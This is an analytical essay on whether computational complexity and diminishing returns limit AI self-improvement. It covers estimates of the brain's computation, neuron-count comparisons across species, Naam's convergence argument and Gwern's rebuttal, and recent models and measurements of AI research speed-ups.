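People also complete long tasks with notes and imperfect memories, using a brain that weighs about 1.5 kg and runs on about 20 watts. Theorems about worst cases therefore don't rule out human-level intelligence in a small, low-power physical system. If everything the brain does is computable, a program with the same abilities must also exist.

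Running that program would probably be feasible too. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 calculations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and he considered anything from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible. At 10^15 a second, 30 years of thought would take about 10^24 calculations, a thousandth of the number used to train GPT-6 Astra. At 10^17 a second, it would take a tenth of the number used in that training.

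This existence argument leaves open how much it costs to find the program, and whether anything more intelligent than a person is affordable.

### Evolution's search

Evolution found the brain's design by trial and error. In 2012 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated the computation needed to repeat that search by simulating the nervous systems of all animals. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to do between 10^31 and 10^44 calculations a second, depending on how detailed the simulation of each neuron must be. Even at the low figure, a year of this would take about 300 billion times the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra. Engineers could skip much of this work, because evolution mostly selected for things other than intelligence, such as resistance to disease.

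On the other hand, evolution may have been lucky, and we can't infer much from our own existence about how lucky it was. Whether intelligent life evolves on half of all suitable planets or on only one in 10^20, it will evolve somewhere in a large enough universe. In either case, intelligent observers will always find that evolution succeeded on their own planet.

Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence that this selection effect does not distort. The ancestors of people and octopuses separated more than 500 million years ago, when their nervous systems were still very simple. Octopuses have since become good at solving problems, and so have crows, on another branch. A planet needs only one intelligent species to have observers, so the selection effect doesn't explain the others. Getting from a simple nervous system to a crow or an octopus therefore probably doesn't take extraordinary luck.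 We have no such evidence about the last step, from ape to human, because it happened only once.

### Tractable cognition

In 2008 van Rooij, who later led the work on Dr Ingenia's problem, argued that theories of the mind should be constrained by the tractable cognition thesis, which holds that people's mental abilities consist of computations a brain can finish in a realistic time. On this view, a theory that people always pick the best of the 2^n combinations of n options must be wrong unless something about real choices makes the task easier.

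Researchers often take "realistic" to mean polynomial time, but van Rooij thought this too strict. A running time can also be realistic if it grows exponentially only in some feature k of the input that stays small in everyday life. For example, a host may want to turn away at most k guests so that no two enemies meet. One of each pair of enemies must be turned away, so the host can pick a pair, try turning away each of the two, and repeat with the pairs that remain, stopping once k guests have been turned away. This gives at most 2^k combinations, however many guests there are. If k is 10 and the list has 1,000 pairs of enemies, checking every combination takes about a million steps. Trying every subset of 1,000 guests would take about 10^301 steps.

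If the thesis is true, human-level thought is tractable for a computer as well. This is compatible with the Ingenia theorem, which is about the computation needed to find a mind's program, not to run it. But the thesis doesn't establish how much computation a larger mind would need. Human brains are all roughly the same size, just as standard chessboards are all 8×8, and a method that is practical at that size may not be practical at ten times the size.

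### Brain size across species

In the 2008 exchange, Robin Z looked for evidence about larger minds in the variation in human brain size. The writer Anatole France reportedly had a brain of less than 1,000 cubic centimetres, while a few people have had brains of more than 2,000. If the resources needed for thinking rose steeply with brain size, people with the largest brains should be in serious difficulty, and they are not. Robin Z concluded that the resources the brain's algorithm needs do not rise very steeply with size, or at least that the bottlenecks have not started at human size.

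The argument from brain size assumes that a brain with twice the volume is working on a problem with twice the size, n. Among adults, however, brain volume correlates only weakly with intelligence test scores. The correlation was about 0.24 in a large 2015 review, so volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. Anatole France, who had an unusually small brain, won the Nobel Prize in Literature. Adult brain volumes also vary only by a factor of about two, which is too narrow a range to rule out much, since the resources needed would only quadruple if they grew as n^2.

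Comparisons between species cover a much wider range. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a way to count neurons by dissolving brain tissue into an even soup of cell nuclei and counting the nuclei in small samples. The table gives some of her group's results.

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons | Neurons per gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse (rodent) | 0.42 g | 71 million | 170 million |
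| Rat (rodent) | 1.8 g | 200 million | 110 million |
| Capybara (rodent) | 76 g | 1.6 billion | 21 million |
| Marmoset (primate) | 7.8 g | 636 million | 82 million |
| Macaque (primate) | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 73 million |
| Human (primate) | 1,500 g | 86 billion | 57 million |

A capybara's brain is about 180 times as heavy as a mouse's but has only 23 times as many neurons, because larger rodents have larger neurons. A human's brain is about 190 times as heavy as a marmoset's and has 135 times as many neurons. On Herculano-Houzel's fitted curves, ten times as many neurons make a rodent brain about 35 times as heavy and a primate brain about 11 times as heavy. A rodent brain with as many neurons as a human one would weigh about 35 kg, roughly four times as much as the brain of a sperm whale, which is the largest of any living animal.

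How practical a larger brain is depends heavily on its design. A biologist who had studied only rodents might have concluded that an animal of human size could not have 86 billion neurons. Energy use does not change this point about design. Herculano-Houzel estimated in 2011 that rodents and primates both use about 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, which comes to about 500 kilocalories a day for a person.

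These figures support Robin Z's claim about the cost of brain tissue, at least for primates, but they don't show how much intelligence the extra tissue provides. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region that helps to control movement. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen notes that a cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but does not seem as good at catching mice as this would suggest, and that a person has 113 times as many as a cat. Gwern infers that each added neuron probably brought a smaller gain than the one before, yet people still remade the planet. The inference about smaller gains rests on an impression, since nobody has a scale for comparing a cat's intelligence with a mouse's.

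### Naam's calculation

The writer Ramez Naam thinks that diminishing returns would prevent runaway improvement in AI. Naam made this argument in *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*, a guest post on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog, and developed it in a second post there, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*. The argument starts with chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard, because the computation needed grows at least as the square of their size, even with the fastest and least accurate methods.

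Naam then supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind also grows as the square of its intelligence, and imagined an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it. If the team's level is 1, and a mind of level x can handle a design of difficulty x, the AI can handle difficulty 2. It can therefore design a mind of level √2, or about 1.41. That is about 70 per cent of the AI's own level, which Naam described as "not escape velocity".

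Under the same rule, the human team, at level 1, could not have built anything above level 1. Gwern also points out that an AI could copy itself, creating a successor at 100 per cent of its own level with almost no effort.

Naam's second post has a better starting point, suggested by a reader named Paul Baumbart. It defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research and assumes that a level-1 mind can create a level-2 mind. If the difficulty of creating a mind grows with the square of its level, a level-1 mind can handle difficulty 4 and a level-2 mind can handle 8. The level-2 mind can therefore build a successor of level √8, or about 2.83, which is higher than its own level. The table continues the calculation for three kinds of difficulty, giving every generation the same amount of time.

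| Generation | Difficulty grows as x | As x^2 | As e^x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First AI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 4 | 2.83 | 2.69 |
| Third | 8 | 3.36 | 2.99 |
| Fourth | 16 | 3.67 | 3.10 |
| Fifth | 32 | 3.83 | 3.13 |
| Limit | none | 4 | 3.15 |

Naam is right that progress converges in the last two columns. But the limits are three or four times the level of the entire human team, and they depend on how much effort each generation can put in. With ten times as much effort, the quadratic limit rises from 4 to 40 and the exponential limit from 3.15 to about 6.1.

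In the calculation, every generation also starts from nothing, whereas engineers build on earlier work. If it takes x^2 units of work in total to reach level x, going from level 10 to level 11 takes 121 − 100 = 21 units, and a mind that does 10 units a year needs 2.1 years. Going from 100 to 101 takes 201 units, and a mind that does 100 units a year needs 2.01 years. Progress is then steady, with no runaway and no limit.

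William Hertling, another novelist, thought no such calculation could settle the matter. In *the singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014), he compared the question to Drake's equation for the number of alien civilisations, which multiplies several probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

### The argument in eight steps

Naam's posts leave some steps unstated between the difficulty of computation and the effects of AI on the world. Gwern fills them in as follows:

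1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or worse.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes.
3. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger cases than the others.
4. Solving a slightly larger case brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. An AI that became the best agent would therefore make little difference.
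7. If each AI makes little difference, all AIs together also make little difference.
8. So AI will have only small long-term effects.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but considers the premises questionable or false. Most real tasks do not require exact answers in the worst case, and SAT solvers can often solve formulas with a million variables. People can also change the task. A warehouse robot that navigates badly can follow barcodes on the floor, and a self-driving car with mediocre vision can measure distances with lasers.

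Agents' resources can differ greatly, so the best agent won't necessarily be only slightly ahead. Suppose one agent has a thousand times as much computing power as another. If a problem takes 2^n steps to solve, the extra power adds only about 10 to the n that the agent can reach, because 2^10 is about 1,000. If it takes n^2 steps, the extra power multiplies n by about 32. So if the weaker agent can reach n = 100, the stronger one can reach about 110 in the first case and about 3,200 in the second. The quadratic difficulty in Naam's calculation would therefore allow a very large lead, and the lead in n stays small only if difficulty is close to exponential.

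Even a small lead can be valuable when agents compete. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second and take the whole prize. A delivery company with a profit margin of a few per cent gains a great deal from routes that are 1 or 2 per cent shorter. Small advantages also accumulate. An investor who earns 8 per cent a year for 50 years ends up with 59 per cent more than one who earns 7 per cent.

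Many AIs can achieve more than one. Finding and training a world-class Go player takes a pool of millions of children and more than 15 years, while AlphaZero only has to be copied to another computer. If computers could run billions of copies of ordinary human minds, society would change enormously, even though no copy would be cleverer than a person.

Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, drew a milder conclusion from complexity theory. He argued that some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers, so people who can make progress on them "need never fear for lack of work". Intelligence consists of many tasks of very different difficulty. Machines play chess and Go better than anyone but struggle to run over rough ground or read body language, so Myhrvold expected plenty of work to remain for people.

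Gwern replies that chess and Go are also hard in the complexity theorist's sense, yet machines mastered them. The theorems apply to brains as much as to computers, so they give people no advantage. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, such as the Navier–Stokes problem, the kind of work Myhrvold thought was safe. Complexity classes are little help in judging whether machines can do physical and social tasks.

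### How much a small gain is worth

Naam's calculation requires a numerical measure of intelligence, and there is no agreed one. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that people could rank AI systems in the same order and still disagree about how far apart the systems are. As with the Hex programs, a steady gain in Elo points is linear growth in rating but exponential growth in the odds of winning.

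Naam's limit also depends on how we measure intelligence. In the quadratic column, the levels are 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36 and so on up to 4. If we square these numbers, the same machines have levels of 1, 4, 8, 11.3 and so on up to 16. If we take logarithms to base 2 instead, the levels are 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on up to 2. The same final machine is therefore four times as intelligent as the team, sixteen times as intelligent, or two points better, depending on the scale. The series converges on all three scales, but we can't tell from any of them whether the final machine could cure cancer or would only be a slightly better colleague.

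The argument therefore depends mostly on the assumption that small gains have small effects. Finding a measurable n is less of an obstacle, because one can define n for a particular purpose. Baumbart, for example, equated intelligence with the ability to do AI research, and the speed of research progress provides evidence of that ability.

### When self-improvement speeds up

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compared AI self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor. Neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. The reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average, and dies out if it leads to fewer. In Enrico Fermi's reactor of 1942, the average was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The corresponding question for AI is how much each improvement helps an AI to improve itself further.

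One position Yudkowsky describes is close to Naam's. If performance grows only with the logarithm of the work invested, reinvesting the gains hardly helps. Using base 10, a million units of work give a performance of 6. Reinvesting that 6 as extra units of work raises performance to only 6.000003.

Yudkowsky leans the other way because of human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it might have if each improvement were exponentially harder than the last. Yudkowsky admits that the argument is very oversimplified. The selection effect weakens it further, because observers would exist only where the later step had succeeded.

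More recent work replaces these analogies with equations from the economics of innovation. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses this one:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The symbols have these meanings:

- A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves.
- E is the amount of research labour.
- λ measures the returns to labour. It is below 1 if twice as many researchers get less than twice as much done, for example because they duplicate one another's work.
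- β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

Suppose AI does all the research and improvements in software reduce the computing power it needs. Doubling A then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. If λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 31 per cent, and raising it tenfold takes about 8.5 doublings.

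The ratio λ/β measures the returns to research, meaning how many times the AI's research ability doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If difficulty grows as the square of ability, as Naam supposed, doubling the total research multiplies ability by √2, which is half a doubling. The returns are then 0.5, too low for acceleration, which requires returns above 1.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates the returns from recent AI progress. It separates efficiency, which lets the same chips run more AI researchers, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. Better efficiency alone eventually fails because the tasks that only people can do delay the rest, while greater capability alone fails because a fixed number of chips has to cover a growing number of tasks. Both kinds of returns must therefore exceed 1.

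The estimate for capability is 3.45, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency it is only 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Naam's 0.5 is near the bottom of that range. Progress became self-sustaining in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. It never did so in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it did in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

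The 49 per cent is best read as a reflection of how little is known. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten, and the figure for capability depends on METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete. The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which could be an obstacle.

### Experiments as a bottleneck

Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 large experiments a year, and testing each new idea takes one. A million AI researchers could then test no more ideas than a few hundred people could. But if better researchers can learn as much from smaller or fewer experiments, more thinking can partly make up for a shortage of chips.

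Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, labour can make up for scarce computing power, and if it is below 1, computing power eventually limits progress. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the companies used much more of it per employee. Measured this way, σ is about 2.6, so labour and computing are good substitutes.

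However, the models and the experiments also grew. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments close to the size of the largest models, instead of raw computing power, they estimated that σ was near zero. In that case, AI progress could accelerate without limit only if new ideas got easier to find over time, which they consider implausible.

There is little evidence for choosing between these results. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 data points, one per company per year, and assumed that research always used a third as much computing as training. Their second model also assumes that the experiments needed to predict a full-sized model's behaviour must grow in proportion to that model. An AI that was better than people at learning from small experiments would ease the bottleneck.

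*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI systems choose experiments, using eight open-ended research tasks such as selecting training data for a language model. The system proposed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the system interpreted the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, and the best expert attempt at each task was the baseline. A system that takes 20 hours to match the score the expert reached in 40 has a multiplier of 2.

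Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert attempt. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If this carried over to research at the leading companies, they could do more and more with the same number of chips.

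The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly. The models' final scores relative to the expert's have doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two trends can differ because additional computation has diminishing returns on scores. If each doubling of computation adds one point, a researcher who gains one point with the same computation has also halved the computation needed to reach the old score. The measured rate at which AI is improving at research thus depends on the scale used, as it did for Naam's levels.

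A classifier checked 540 of the models' submissions for new ideas and found none with a component missing from the published literature. The experts' submissions had no such component either, so the tasks may not require new ideas. The tasks are also much smaller than the leading companies' experiments, and a computer can score them quickly. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

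### How far and how fast

Higher returns may still not produce runaway growth, because every round of improvement takes time. Ray Solomonoff pointed out in 1985 that if AI did the work of making computers faster, each doubling of speed would halve the time to the next. If the first doubling took two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, speed would become infinite within four years. Ord argues that this result depends on the rounds becoming arbitrarily short. If a round can never take less than a month, speed eventually doubles once a month, which is about 4,000-fold a year, but it never becomes infinite.

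Ord also expects improvement to level off at some point, perhaps because of limits in the training data, the chips or the type of algorithm. Those limits could lie well above human ability or near where the process starts, and current measurements can't show which. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from July 2026, Ord says self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but he finds one credible.

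AI could also improve hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes how, if better software alone isn't enough, progress could still accelerate once AI also designs better chips, or designs them and builds the factories that make them. These feedback loops would be slower than improving software alone, since a chip factory takes years to build.

Machines could pass the human level without this kind of acceleration if ordinary research continued for long enough. They could also do so quickly. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, each year would bring ten years of progress at the old rate.
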